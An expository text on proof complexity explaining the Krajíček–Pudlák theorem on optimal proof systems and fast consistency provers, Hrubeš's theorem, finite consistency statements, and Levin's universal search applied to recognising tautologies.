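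A proof of CON^N would also prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. If NP = coNP, then every true finite consistency statement has a certificate of length polynomial in n. Pudlák takes these statements as the axioms of a single theory S, padding each with its certificate so that a fast algorithm can recognise it. S then has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) for every T, so CON^N is false.

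CON^N also implies that the upper bound fails for some theories with infinitely many axioms. Under CON^N, there is a theory T whose finite consistency S cannot prove in polynomial length. Let S′ be S with the true axiom "x is not a T-proof of a contradiction" added for every string x. S already proves each of these axioms by a short calculation, so S′ has the same theorems as S. But S′ has no polynomial-length proofs of its own finite consistency. If it did, S would have polynomial-length proofs of Con_S′(n), and hence of Con_T(n), because any contradiction in T would immediately contradict one of the new axioms. Pudlák credits the question behind this result to Fedor Pakhomov.

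### A finite version of Hilbert's programme

David Hilbert hoped to justify strong mathematical theories by proving their consistency in a weak theory about finite calculations. *Provability of Consistency*, a post on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, explains how Gödel's theorem prevents this. Peano arithmetic typically proves the consistency of any weaker theory W. If W could prove that Peano arithmetic is right about consistency statements, W would prove its own consistency.

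Finite consistency statements allow a more modest programme, because W proves each of them and only the length of the proofs is in doubt. If CON^N is false, some reasonable theory, such as a fragment of Peano arithmetic, might have proofs of length p(n) for the finite consistency of every consistent theory. Krajíček and Pudlák observe that, if p is a small polynomial, this would realise Hilbert's programme in "a modified, finitistic sense". With p(n) = n², for example, a proof that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory has no contradiction of at most 1,000,000 bits would take up 10^12 bits, or 125 gigabytes, which a computer could check. Krajíček and Pudlák conjecture that even this programme is impossible.

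*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers what this would mean for a mathematician with ultrafinitist leanings, who regards only statements about numbers of feasible size as meaningful. For her, Con_T(n) with n near the limit of feasibility would be a reasonable substitute for consistency. Proving it from principles she accepts would convince her that searching for contradictions is pointless. But if such proofs must have more than polynomial length, any proof she can read rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

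This argument also applies, to a lesser degree, to polynomial-length proofs, since a proof of length n² excludes only contradictions far shorter than itself. CON^N would not show that the proof for n = 1,000,000 is unmanageably long, because a length that eventually exceeds every polynomial may still be manageable at that n.

### Hrubeš's theorem

A theory S can have polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of a theory that proves more than S. Pavel Hrubeš showed this in unpublished work, and Pudlák gives the proof. The result refutes a stronger conjecture than CON^N+, which says that S never has such proofs for a theory that proves more than S. That conjecture might be suggested by the fact that if a theory T proves more sentences than S, then some sentences that both theories prove have much shorter proofs in T.

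Let S be finitely axiomatised and sequential, and let T be any theory that contains S. Hrubeš showed that there is a true sentence φ that T does not prove, although S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_R(n), where R is S with φ as an extra axiom. The sentence refers to its own proofs, in a variation on a construction by J. Barkley Rosser. In S, φ is equivalent to the statement

for every T-proof x of φ, there is an S-proof y of ¬φ with |y| ≤ 2^|x|.

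Suppose T had a proof x of φ. If S had a proof of ¬φ of length at most 2^|x|, then T would prove ¬φ because it contains S. If S had no such proof, T could prove this by a finite search, and would therefore prove ¬φ. T would be inconsistent in both cases, so it does not prove φ. Since no such x exists, φ is vacuously true.

A contradiction in R amounts to an S-proof of ¬φ. For each n, the following argument can be carried out in S and gives a short proof of Con_R(n).

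1. Suppose y is an S-proof of ¬φ of length at most n.
2. If x is a T-proof of φ with 2^|x| ≥ n, then y is short enough to be the proof that φ requires for x.
3. Fewer than n numbers x have 2^|x| < n. S can check each of them and confirm that none is a T-proof of φ. For n = 1,000,000 there are about 524,000 of them, compared with 2^1,000,000 candidates in the exhaustive search for contradictions.
4. It follows that φ holds. The reasoning so far gives an S-proof of φ whose length is polynomial in n. Together with y it forms a contradiction in S of length at most p(n), for some polynomial p.
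5. By the upper bound from partial truth definitions, S has a polynomial-length proof that it has no contradiction of length p(n). So y does not exist.

The exponential allowance 2^|x| in φ makes step 3 cheap, because it leaves only very short candidates to check.

The theorem applies however strong T is. Even if T proves the consistency of S and all the arithmetical theorems of set theory, S still has polynomial-length proofs of finite consistency for some axiom that T cannot prove. A true axiom can therefore be very hard to prove without requiring long proofs of finite consistency. This does not affect CON^N+, because CON^N+ concerns only theories that prove S consistent, and nobody has shown that Hrubeš's construction can produce one.

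The sentence φ is artificial, but Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, found a natural example. Peano arithmetic is the union of a sequence of fragments with more and more induction. Let F be a certain computable function that grows too fast for Peano arithmetic to prove that F(x) exists for every x. The slow consistency statement is that, for every x, if F(x) exists, then fragment number x is consistent. Peano arithmetic does not prove this statement, but for each n it has a proof, of length polynomial in n, that adding the statement as an axiom produces no contradiction of length at most n. Each proof combines a general theorem, that there is no such contradiction if F(n) exists, with a polynomial-length proof that F(n) exists.

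Slow consistency is weaker than ordinary consistency. Peano arithmetic does not prove its ordinary consistency even with slow consistency as an extra axiom. Freund and Pakhomov show that their general theorem becomes false if ordinary consistency replaces slow consistency, so their method cannot refute CON^N+. It is still open whether Peano arithmetic has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of the theory formed by adding Peano arithmetic's ordinary consistency statement to its axioms.

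## The Krajíček–Pudlák theorem, step by step

CON^N is the conjecture that no single theory has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of every consistent theory. Krajíček and Pudlák proved in 1989 that a theory with such proofs exists if and only if an optimal proof system exists. Their proof is fairly short. It converts theories into proof systems and vice versa, and shows that short proofs stay short.

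### Two groups of equivalent statements

The full theorem concerns nine statements. The first five are about the length of proofs:

- (1) There is a true theory T such that, for every consistent theory S, the sentences Con_S(n) have T-proofs of length polynomial in n.
- (2) There is an optimal proof system.
- (3) There is a proof system in which the members of every NP set of tautologies have proofs of polynomial length.
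- (4) There is a proof system in which the same holds for every sparse set of tautologies that an algorithm can recognise in polynomial time.
- (5) Every coNP set A has a proof system, with proofs of membership in A, in which the same holds for every sparse subset of A that an algorithm can recognise in polynomial time.

A set is sparse if, for some polynomial p, it has at most p(n) members of length at most n. The pigeonhole formulas form a sparse set, since there is one for each number of pigeons. The polynomial that bounds the proof lengths may depend on S in statement (1), and on the chosen set of formulas in (3), (4) and (5).

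The other four statements are about constructing proofs efficiently:

- (6) There is a true theory T such that, for every consistent theory S, some algorithm writes a T-proof of Con_S(n) in time polynomial in n.
- (7) There is a p-optimal proof system.
- (8) and (9) There is, in a certain sense, a fastest algorithm for recognising tautologies, and likewise for every other coNP set.

Statements (1) to (5) are equivalent, and so are statements (6) to (9). The second group implies the first, because every p-optimal system is optimal. Nobody knows whether the first group implies the second, so an optimal system might exist without a p-optimal one. Krajíček and Pudlák note that NE = coNE would make the first group true, and E = NE would make the second group true.

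Joosten (2006), in *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers*, calls the theory T of statement (1) a fast consistency prover. This is a consistent theory that has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of every consistent theory. In these terms, the core of the theorem is that a fast consistency prover exists if and only if an optimal proof system does.

### From theories to proof systems and back

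The first translation takes a true theory T to the proof system P(T), in which a proof of a formula A is a T-proof of "A is a tautology". The second goes the other way. For a proof system P, let S(P) be S^1_2 with one extra axiom, the soundness statement for P:

for all w and A, if w is a P-proof of A, then A is a tautology.

Since P is sound, the axiom is true, so S(P) is a true theory and therefore consistent. Krajíček and Pudlák used a small finite set of true axioms instead of S^1_2, and Krajíček later gave the proof with S^1_2.

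Because S(P) proves in one line that P is sound, P(S(P)) p-simulates P.

However, the two translations are not inverses. If P is extended Frege, S^1_2 already proves the extra axiom, so S(P) has the same theorems as S^1_2. Translating back gives P(S^1_2), which is probably much stronger than extended Frege. As evidence, Krajíček and Pudlák point out that the soundness of P(S^1_2) implies the consistency of S^1_2. But even bounded arithmetic with exponentiation, a considerably stronger theory than S^1_2, cannot prove the consistency of Robinson's arithmetic, which has addition and multiplication but no induction.

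Pudlák calls P(T) the strong proof system of T. The weak proof system of T, if there is one, is the strongest system that T proves sound, such as extended Frege for S^1_2. Most work on particular theories uses the weak system, because the theory proves the system sound and the system has short proofs of the propositional translations of the theory's theorems. *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (2026), for example, uses this correspondence to move between theories of arithmetic and systems such as extended Frege. The 1989 theorem needs the strong system, which exists for every true theory.

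### Writing Con_S(n) as a tautology

Con_S(n) is a sentence of arithmetic, so a propositional proof system cannot prove it directly. We need a propositional formula τ_S(n) that is a tautology exactly when Con_S(n) is true.

A polynomial-time program can check whether a string of n bits contains an S-proof of 0 = 1, possibly followed by blanks. For a fixed n, we can unroll the program into a circuit, which is a list of gates that each compute "and", "or" or "not" from the input bits or from earlier gates. Because the program runs in polynomial time, the circuit has polynomially many gates. The formula τ_S(n) has a variable for every input bit and every gate. It means that if every gate variable has the value its gate computes, then the last gate has the value 0.

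A toy circuit with two input bits p₁ and p₂ and three gates shows the pattern:

[(g₁ ≡ p₁ ∧ p₂) ∧ (g₂ ≡ ¬p₁) ∧ (g₃ ≡ g₁ ∧ g₂)] → ¬g₃.

This formula is a tautology because g₃ could be true only if p₁ were both true and false. If some input did make the last gate true, that input and the resulting gate values would falsify the formula. Similarly, an S-proof of 0 = 1 with at most n bits would give an assignment that falsifies τ_S(n), and every falsifying assignment contains such a proof.

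The tautology τ_S(n) is much longer than the sentence Con_S(n). For n = 1,000,000, the tautology has a million variables for the input alone. This is why the theorem measures the length of proofs of Con_S(n) against n rather than against the length of the sentence.

The theory must also be able to recognise that τ_S(n) and Con_S(n) amount to the same thing. Krajíček and Pudlák show that, for each n, a suitable base theory has a polynomial-length proof of

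Con_S(n) if and only if τ_S(n) is a tautology,

and that an algorithm can write these proofs in time polynomial in n. They add a true axiom to the base theory, stating that the translation program always produces the right formula, so that only the run of the program on n remains to be verified. Joosten works in S^1_2 without an extra axiom. Since it has no exponentiation, S^1_2 does not prove that 2^n exists for every n, but for any single n it can write 2^n as a numeral of about n digits. This is short enough when the proof may be polynomial in n.

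### An optimal system gives short consistency proofs

Let P be an optimal proof system and let S be any consistent theory. The claim is that S(P) has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n).

1. Construct a rival Q that accepts all P-proofs and also accepts, for each n, a certain row of marks as a proof of τ_S(n). The row is as long as the time it takes to compute τ_S(n), which is polynomial in n, so Q can check it in polynomial time. Because S is consistent, every τ_S(n) is a tautology, and Q is sound.
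2. Since P is optimal, it simulates Q. Therefore each τ_S(n) has a P-proof d_n of length polynomial in n.
3. S(P) proves "d_n is a P-proof of τ_S(n)" by writing out the computation that checks d_n.
4. By the soundness axiom, S(P) proves that τ_S(n) is a tautology.
5. By the equivalence from the translation, S(P) proves Con_S(n).

Every step after the second adds at most a polynomial amount of length, so S(P) is the theory T that statement (1) requires.

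The argument uses the consistency of S only in the first step, where S must be consistent but nobody has to prove that it is. For example, let S be set theory with an axiom asserting that some extremely large infinite set exists. If S is consistent, Q is a sound proof system, even if no mathematician can ever be sure of this. The optimal system P must then have short proofs of the formulas τ_S(n), and S(P) must have short proofs of the finite consistency of S.

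Joosten finds this hard to believe. A theory might have a clever way to summarise all short proofs in a weaker theory, but for a much stronger theory he sees no alternative to listing the roughly 2^n candidate proofs and noting that none proves a contradiction. Requiring that an algorithm can recognise the axioms in polynomial time doesn't rule out strong theories, because a single axiom can assert the consistency of set theory with the largest cardinals anyone has proposed.

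This intuition is reasonable, but it assumes a link between logical strength and proof length that does not always hold. Hrubeš's theorem shows that there are true axioms that a strong theory cannot prove, even though a weak theory has short proofs that adding them leads to no short contradiction. Joosten himself remarks that S(P) consists of a weak arithmetic and an assumption about a hypothetical proof system, and that neither seems to have much to do with strength.

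### Short consistency proofs give an optimal system

For the converse, let T be a true theory with polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n) for every consistent S. We claim that P(T) is optimal. Let Q be any other proof system, and let w be a Q-proof of length n of a formula A. We may assume A is no longer than w, since attaching A to the end of each proof changes the lengths only polynomially.

1. The theory S(Q) proves that A is a tautology. It writes out the computation that checks w and applies its soundness axiom. Let q(n) be a polynomial bound on the length of this proof.
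2. T proves that S(Q) has such a proof, by a step-by-step verification of the proof from step 1.
3. T proves that if A is not a tautology, then S(Q) has a proof of this fact of length at most r(n), for some polynomial r. The reason is that a falsifying assignment has at most n bits, and S(Q) can evaluate A under it.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves that if A is not a tautology, then S(Q) has a contradiction of length at most 10(r(n) + q(n)). The factor 10 is a generous allowance for joining the two proofs.
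5. Q is sound, so S(Q) is consistent. By assumption, T has a polynomial-length proof that S(Q) has no contradiction of length at most 10(r(n) + q(n)).
6. T therefore proves that A is a tautology.

The result is a P(T)-proof of A of length polynomial in n. Since Q was arbitrary, P(T) is optimal.

No theory proves the soundness of every sound program, so we cannot always use the much simpler argument given earlier, which requires T to prove that Q is sound. The present argument only requires T to prove that S(Q) has no contradictions up to a given length, and the proof may be different for each length. T need not prove the axiom of S(Q), or even that S(Q) is consistent.

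Step 3 is essential. A proof in S(Q) that A is a tautology is not by itself enough for T to prove that A is a tautology, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. Step 3 closes this gap because a false claim of this kind always has a short refutation, which would contradict the proof. The same argument fails for claims of the form "there is a certificate such that ...". A consistent theory that contains S^1_2 cannot prove a false claim of this form about certificates of bounded length, but the shortest refutation may have exponential length, so excluding short contradictions is not enough.

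For such claims, Pudlák introduced a finite reflection principle, the sentence that every claim of the NP form with a proof in T of length at most n is true. Khaniki proved the corresponding equivalence, that some theory has polynomial-length proofs of these sentences for every consistent theory T if and only if there is an optimal proof system for a larger class of formulas. These formulas begin with "there are truth values for the variables y such that" and hold under every assignment to the remaining variables.

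### The growth of a single proof

Suppose the rival's proof w has 1,000 symbols, and assume the following for simplicity. The proof in S(Q) that A is a tautology has length n², and a refutation of A in S(Q) would have the same length if A were false. Verifying a proof squares its length. The T-proofs of Con_S(Q)(m) have length m².

| Part of the argument | Length in general | Length for n = 1,000 |
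|---|---|---|
| Rival proof w | n | 1,000 |
| Proof in S(Q) that A is a tautology | n² | 1,000,000 |
| Verification of that proof in T | n⁴ | 10^12 |
| Length up to which T must exclude contradictions | 20n² | 20,000,000 |
| T-proof that there are none | 400n⁴ | 4 × 10^14 |

The final proof has a little over 4 × 10^14 symbols, or about 400 terabytes at one byte per symbol. Nearly all of this is the finite consistency proof. If T could prove that Q is sound for proofs of every length, the final proof would need only about a million symbols under the same assumptions, plus the fixed soundness proof.

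Krajíček tracks the exponents in general. If w has length m, the contradiction to exclude has length at most m^d for some constant d. If Con_S(Q)(n) has T-proofs of length at most n^t, the final proof has length at most about m^(dt). Both exponents may depend on Q. Different rivals give different theories S(Q), and the assumption about T allows t to grow without limit as the rivals become more complicated. P(T) is still optimal, because the definition of optimality allows a different polynomial for each rival.

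The two halves of the proof also show that it makes no difference whether theories may have infinitely many axioms. Krajíček and Pudlák consider only theories with finitely many, while Krajíček's later version allows any set of axioms that an algorithm can recognise in polynomial time. Suppose T has short proofs of finite consistency for every finitely axiomatised theory. For every rival Q, S(Q) has finitely many axioms, so P(T) is optimal. By the first half of the proof, S(P(T)) then has short proofs of finite consistency for every theory the later version allows.

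### Why sparse sets of tautologies are enough

For every tautology, an optimal proof system must have a proof at most polynomially longer than the shortest proof in any other system. Statement (4) appears much weaker, since a sparse set contains only polynomially many of the exponentially many formulas of a given length.

This is enough because the proof of the first half used the optimality of P only to obtain short P-proofs of the formulas τ_S(n). For a fixed S, these formulas form a sparse set, with one for each n, and an algorithm can recognise them in polynomial time by computing τ_S(n) and comparing it with the input. So if P satisfies statement (4), S(P) still has short proofs of Con_S(n) for every consistent S. By the second half, P(S(P)) is then optimal. The argument does not show that P itself is optimal.

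An optimal proof system therefore exists if and only if some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency formulas τ_S(n) for every consistent S.

The propositional soundness formulas from Cook's theorem can play the same role. Krajíček shows that extended Frege p-simulates any rival Q once it has the soundness formulas for Q as extra axioms. These formulas form a sparse set that is easy to recognise, so every rival is at most as strong as extended Frege with a simple list of extra axioms. A candidate for an optimal proof system therefore only needs to be compared with systems of this form.

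Statement (3) covers any NP set of tautologies, sparse or not. It follows directly from the existence of an optimal system P. If X is an NP set of tautologies, its certificates can serve as proofs of its members in another proof system, so P must have proofs of them that are at most polynomially longer. This does not make P polynomially bounded, because the set of all tautologies is in NP only if NP = coNP.

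Statement (5) extends the result from TAUT to all coNP sets. For a coNP set A, take a polynomial-time function F such that x belongs to A exactly when F(x) is a tautology, and count a proof of F(x) in the system from statement (3) as a proof that x belongs to A. If X is an easily recognised subset of A, its image F(X) may be harder to recognise, because this requires finding an x in X that F maps to the given formula. But x is a certificate, provided that F does not shorten its inputs too much, so F(X) is in NP and statement (3) applies. Taking A to be TAUT gives statement (4), which completes the circle of implications. The choice of propositional logic is therefore not important, and *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain* (2019) accordingly formulates the conjectures for every coNP set that is as hard as TAUT.

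Joosten points out that if an optimal system exists, every set of tautologies that an algorithm can recognise in polynomial time has polynomial-length proofs in it. If NP ≠ coNP also holds, some tautologies have no short proofs in this system, but nobody could collect them in a set that is easy to recognise. He suggests that this might explain why lower bounds for ordinary propositional calculi have been so difficult to prove. Researchers usually prove such bounds for a regular family of formulas, like the pigeonhole formulas, and every such family would have short proofs in an optimal system. This would explain the difficulty only if the ordinary calculi were optimal or close to it, and nobody has shown that.

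### The p-optimal version

Both halves of the proof also work when "there is a short proof" becomes "an algorithm can write the proof in polynomial time".

Let P be p-optimal. The strings that the rival Q accepts as proofs of τ_S(n) are easy to write, and the p-simulation translates them into P-proofs d_n in polynomial time. The remaining steps verify computations, so an algorithm can write the complete S(P)-proof of Con_S(n). Therefore, statement (7) implies statement (6).

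Now suppose that, for every consistent theory S, an algorithm writes T-proofs of Con_S(n). Given a Q-proof w, a translation program runs Q on w, writes out the proof in S(Q) and its verification in T, and calls the algorithm for Con_S(Q) with the required bound. The program's output is a P(T)-proof of the same formula, so P(T) is p-optimal.

Khaniki lists a third condition equivalent to the existence of a p-optimal system: there is a theory T such that every proof system has at least one description that T proves sound. No theory can prove the soundness of every sound program, but this condition could still hold because a proof system has many descriptions. For example, if a program M never halts, the system Q_M from the earlier discussion of soundness is just a Frege system, which has a simpler description that does not mention M.

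To see why the condition is equivalent, let P be p-optimal and let g translate Q-proofs into P-proofs. Q can then be described by a program that takes a Q-proof w, computes the formula A that w proves, checks that g(w) is a P-proof of A, and only then outputs A. The check always succeeds, so the program computes the same function as Q. S(P) proves that the program is sound, because the program outputs a formula only after finding a P-proof of it. The program has to run g, so this argument does not work if P is optimal but not p-optimal. Conversely, if T proves the soundness of some description of Q, then P(T) p-simulates Q.

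### One polynomial for all theories

In statement (1), every theory S may have its own polynomial. Krajíček and Pudlák also consider two stronger statements in which one polynomial has to work for all theories:

- (10) There are a true theory T and a polynomial p(x, y) such that, for every consistent theory S and every n, Con_S(n) has a T-proof of length at most p(|S|, n).
- (11) There are also a single algorithm and such a polynomial for which the algorithm writes a T-proof of Con_S(n), given S and n, in time at most p(|S|, n).

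Every theory S here has finitely many axioms, and |S| is the length of the list of those axioms. The bound has to depend on |S| because the sentence Con_S(n) includes a description of S, so no polynomial in n alone could bound even the length of the sentence for every S.

Krajíček and Pudlák point out that NP = coNP implies statement (10) and P = NP implies statement (11). The first implication holds because, if NP = coNP, true finite consistency statements have certificates of length polynomial in |S| and n. T can then be S^1_2 with the true axiom that these certificates are reliable.

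The converse implications also hold, by an argument Joosten uses for a closely related statement. For any tautology A, let S_A be the base theory with the extra axiom "A is a tautology". The length of its list of axioms grows linearly with |A|.

1. T proves that if A is not a tautology, then S_A has a contradiction of length at most r(|A|), for a fixed polynomial r. The contradiction consists of the extra axiom and the evaluation of A under a falsifying assignment.
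2. By statement (10), T proves that S_A has no contradiction of this length, and the length of the proof is polynomial in |A|.
3. T therefore has a polynomial-length proof that A is a tautology.

Since A was arbitrary, P(T) is polynomially bounded and NP = coNP. If we use statement (1) instead of statement (10), the second step fails because each S_A is a different theory, and its polynomial might be n² for one tautology and n^1000 for another.

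The same construction shows that statement (11) implies P = NP. To test any formula A, run the algorithm on S_A for the permitted time and check whether it has written a T-proof that S_A has no contradiction of length r(|A|). If A is a tautology, the algorithm will have written such a proof. If A is not a tautology, S_A has a contradiction of that length, so no such proof exists, because T is true. This test decides in polynomial time whether A is a tautology.

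Joosten instead measures the complexity of a theory by the exponent l for which an algorithm can recognise its axioms in time proportional to n^l. He calls a theory an unlikely fast consistency prover if a single polynomial in n^l bounds the length of its finite consistency proofs for all theories, and he shows that one exists if and only if NP = coNP. The theories S_A all have the same exponent l, so the argument above applies. It is not known whether the existence of an ordinary fast consistency prover also implies NP = coNP. If one existed and NP ≠ coNP, it would have polynomial-length finite consistency proofs for each theory, but no single polynomial in n^l would bound their length for all theories.

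### Theories whose axioms are hard to recognise

Joosten also shows that fast consistency provers do not exist if theories may have any axioms that an algorithm can list, with no time limit for recognising them. Given a true theory S of this kind, he constructs a theory T whose axioms include all theorems of S and the principle that whatever S proves is true. A single line of a T-proof may then be a sentence whose shortest proof in S is very long. Using a self-referential sentence like the one in Friedman's lower bound, Joosten proves that no computable function bounds the length of the S-proofs of Con_T(n).

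The construction fails under a polynomial time limit, because an algorithm would have to recognise the theorems of S quickly without seeing their proofs. The conclusion also fails, since exhaustive search then gives proofs of length exponential in n. Joosten conjectures a more modest result for theories with a time limit: for every true theory S and every exponent l, there is a true theory T such that the S-proofs of Con_T(n) are longer than n^l. Ruling out a fast consistency prover would require a single theory T that works for all exponents.

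## Optimal proof systems and the fastest way to recognise tautologies

A p-optimal proof system exists if and only if there is an algorithm for TAUT that no other algorithm beats by more than a polynomial on any tautology. This is the equivalence of statements (7) and (8) in the Krajíček–Pudlák theorem.

### What statement (8) requires

Statement (8) asks for an algorithm M that correctly decides whether a formula is a tautology. For every other correct algorithm M′ there must be a polynomial p such that, for every tautology A,

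time of M on A ≤ p(|A|, time of M′ on A).

The inequality must hold for each tautology separately, whereas complexity theorists usually compare worst cases over all inputs of a given length. M therefore has to be fast wherever any other correct algorithm is fast. For example, an algorithm can recognise the pigeonhole formulas by their shape, accept them immediately, and use truth tables for everything else. This algorithm is correct, so M must also accept the pigeonhole formulas in polynomial time. Chen and Flum, in *On Optimal Inverters*, prove more generally that M must run in polynomial time on every set of tautologies that an algorithm can recognise in polynomial time.

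The inequality does not limit M's running time on formulas that are not tautologies. For this reason *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find* (2024) uses the term "almost optimal algorithm", while Chen and Flum prefer "optimal acceptor". M need not be fast on tautologies either. If every algorithm takes exponential time on some tautologies, so does M. Statement (9) is that every coNP set has an algorithm of this kind.

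Some sets have no fastest algorithm. Chen and Flum present an example due to Larry Stockmeyer. Let Q₀ contain the code of every program that does not accept its own code within 2^n steps, where n is the length of the code. Suppose a program B accepts exactly the members of Q₀. Then B's code must be in Q₀, and B needs more than 2^n steps to accept it. Adding useless instructions to B gives infinitely many programs with the same behaviour, and B is just as slow on their codes. A new program can accept all these codes immediately and run B on everything else, which makes it far faster than B on infinitely many members of Q₀. Every algorithm for Q₀ can be improved this way, so none is the fastest. Q₀ is decidable in time 2^O(n). Nobody knows how to carry out this argument for TAUT.

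### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin showed that an optimal search algorithm exists for any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a satisfying assignment for a formula. The algorithm numbers all programs. It runs the first step of program 1, then the second step of program 1 and the first step of program 2, and so on, adding one program each round. Whenever a program halts, the algorithm evaluates the formula under that program's output and stops if the formula is true.

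Incorrect programs only waste time, because their outputs fail the check. If program j finds a satisfying assignment and the check succeeds after t steps in total, the search ends within about (t + j)² steps. Since j is fixed for any given program, the search is at most polynomially slower than that program. The overhead from j is enormous in practice, because a 1,000-bit program can have a number near 2^1000.

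Yuri Gurevich concluded from this that if P = NP, Levin's search already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time whenever they exist. Nobody would need to discover a new algorithm, only to prove that this one runs in polynomial time.

### Why the search does not settle TAUT

Levin's search relies on checking each program's output, but a bare answer of "yes, A is a tautology" gives it nothing to check. A program that answers "yes" to every formula halts almost immediately, so a search that accepted the first "yes" would accept every formula. The search could run only correct programs, but Hirsch and Itsykson (2009), in *On Optimal Heuristic Randomized Semidecision Procedures, with Application to Proof Complexity*, point out that nobody knows an efficient way to list them. They show that an optimal algorithm exists if it may make a small number of errors.

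Levin's search cannot recognise tautologies by looking for a falsifying assignment, because a tautology has none and the search never ends. Even for satisfiable formulas, it is optimal only among algorithms that produce a satisfying assignment. An algorithm that only answers yes or no can be used to find one by fixing the variables one at a time, but it must then decide other formulas, some of which may take it much longer.

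Recognising that a formula is satisfiable can also be much easier than finding an assignment that satisfies it. For each number x, there is a formula whose satisfying assignments encode the prime factors of x. All formulas of this type are satisfiable, so a program can accept them by checking their form, but finding a satisfying assignment means factoring x, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that. Chen and Flum use formulas of this type to show that, if NP ∩ coNP ≠ P, Levin's search does not give an optimal acceptor for the satisfiable formulas.

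Another possibility is to run only programs that some true theory T, such as set theory, proves correct. Chen and Flum show that this gives an acceptor at most polynomially slower than every algorithm that T proves correct. Like the universal checker described earlier, it may be more than polynomially slower than a correct algorithm that T cannot prove correct. T also cannot prove the acceptor correct. If P ≠ NP, a theory that extends T proves that this acceptor for TAUT is correct exactly when it proves that T is consistent.

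### The 1989 construction

Krajíček and Pudlák's algorithm M accepts a program's answer once it has found a proof that this particular answer cannot be wrong, which avoids the need to prove the program itself correct.

Let T be a theory as in statement (6), so that for every consistent theory S some algorithm writes T-proofs of Con_S(n) in time polynomial in n. For each program i, let S_i be a weak base theory with the extra axiom "if program i accepts A, then A is a tautology". Suppose program i accepts a formula A of length n after j steps. As with the theories S(Q) earlier, there are polynomials p and q such that S_i has a proof of length at most q(j, i, n) that A is a tautology and, if A is not a tautology, also a proof of length at most p(n) that it is not. A wrong answer would therefore give S_i a contradiction of length at most L = 10(p(n) + q(j, i, n)). If T proves Con_{S_i}(L), no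 such contradiction exists, so A is a tautology, though program i may still be wrong about other formulas.

Given A, M works in rounds with programs 0 to n, where program 0 checks every truth assignment. Round m has three parts:

1. Run each program for one more step on A.
2. Run each program for one more step on each of the numbers 1 to m, in case it writes consistency proofs.
3. Check whether some program i has accepted A and some program k has written a T-proof of Con_{S_i}(L) for the corresponding L. If so, accept A.

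If program 0 finishes first, M gives the same answer as program 0. M never accepts a formula wrongly, because T is true.

To see that M is fast enough, let program i be any correct algorithm. Then the axiom of S_i is true and S_i is consistent. By statement (6), some program k writes the T-proofs of Con_{S_i}(L) in time polynomial in L. When n is at least as large as both i and k, M runs both programs and accepts A after a number of rounds polynomial in n and j. Only finitely many formulas have length less than i or k, so they affect only the constants.

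The overhead can still be huge. Suppose A has length 1,000 and the rival accepts it in 1,000,000 steps. If p(n) = n² and q(j, i, n) = j², then L is about 10^13. If program k takes L² steps, M needs at least 10^26 steps to obtain the consistency proof.

The argument needs p-optimality for this last step. M is not given the program that writes the consistency proofs, so part 2 uses a version of Levin's search, which works because M can check a T-proof. But some program must write the proofs in polynomial time. An optimal system that is not p-optimal would guarantee only that short proofs exist, and M might need exponential time to find them.

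The construction uses only the fact that every formula outside TAUT has a short certificate showing that it is outside. Non-members of any coNP set have such certificates, so statement (9) also follows.

For the converse, suppose M satisfies statement (8), and let S be any consistent theory. An algorithm can recognise the tautologies τ_S(n), which express Con_S(n), in polynomial time, so M must also accept them in polynomial time. In a weak theory with the axiom "M accepts only tautologies", a record of M's run on τ_S(n) can be turned into a proof of Con_S(n). An algorithm can write these proofs in polynomial time, so this theory satisfies statement (6).

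### Computations as proofs

Chen and Flum give a shorter way to get an optimal acceptor from a p-optimal system P. They apply Levin's search to P-proofs. Let B be any correct algorithm for TAUT. The record of a run in which B accepts A can serve as a proof of A, so B defines a proof system. Because P is p-optimal, a polynomial-time algorithm translates these records into P-proofs. Levin's search therefore includes a program that runs B and translates the record, so the search is at most polynomially slower than B.

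The same idea gives lower bounds on the running time of algorithms. Krajíček's *A note on SAT algorithms and proof complexity* considers programs that look for a satisfying assignment. When such a program correctly reports that ¬A has none, its run amounts to a proof of A. For the simplest backtracking method, these runs correspond exactly to resolution proofs in which each derived clause is used only once. More generally, suppose a proof system P meets some mild conditions and has polynomial-length proofs of the formulas that express an algorithm's soundness. If the shortest P-proofs of some tautologies have length ℓ, the algorithm needs at least ℓ^ε steps to reject their negations, for some fixed ε > 0.

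### The best way to search for proofs

*Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, by Krajíček, asks whether there is an optimal way to search for propositional proofs. He defines a proof search algorithm as a proof system together with an algorithm that finds a proof in it for every tautology. For a fixed system P, Levin's search is optimal. It checks each candidate proof with P, so on any tautology it is at most polynomially slower than any other algorithm that finds P-proofs.

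If competing algorithms may use any proof system, an optimal search algorithm exists exactly when a p-optimal system exists. Given a p-optimal system, Levin's search for its proofs is optimal because any proof a competitor finds can be translated into that system in polynomial time. Conversely, suppose Levin's search for P-proofs is optimal across all systems, where P contains resolution and its proofs stay short when constants replace variables. For any system Q, take its propositional soundness formulas, one for each length n. Define a new system in which a row of n marks proves the n-th soundness formula and every other string counts as a resolution proof. A search algorithm for this system can write down the marks immediately, so Levin's search must find P-proofs of the soundness formulas in polynomial time. By Cook's argument, P then p-simulates Q.

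Krajíček uses the pigeonhole formulas to show a weakness in this way of comparing search algorithms. Any search algorithm for resolution counts as strictly better once it includes a stored method for writing extended resolution proofs of these formulas, even though the method handles only one family of formulas. Krajíček considered comparisons that ignore such families but found them unintuitive. He concludes that the search problem "is simply the p-optimality problem".

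### Short proofs that are hard to find

If a proof system is not automatable, no algorithm can always find a proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Atserias and Müller show that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. For a set of clauses φ, they use a formula stating that φ has no resolution refutation of length s, where s is a suitable polynomial in the number of variables. If φ is satisfiable, this formula has a short resolution proof, built around a satisfying assignment. If φ is unsatisfiable, any resolution proof of it has exponential length. An algorithm that automated resolution would therefore decide in polynomial time whether φ is satisfiable.

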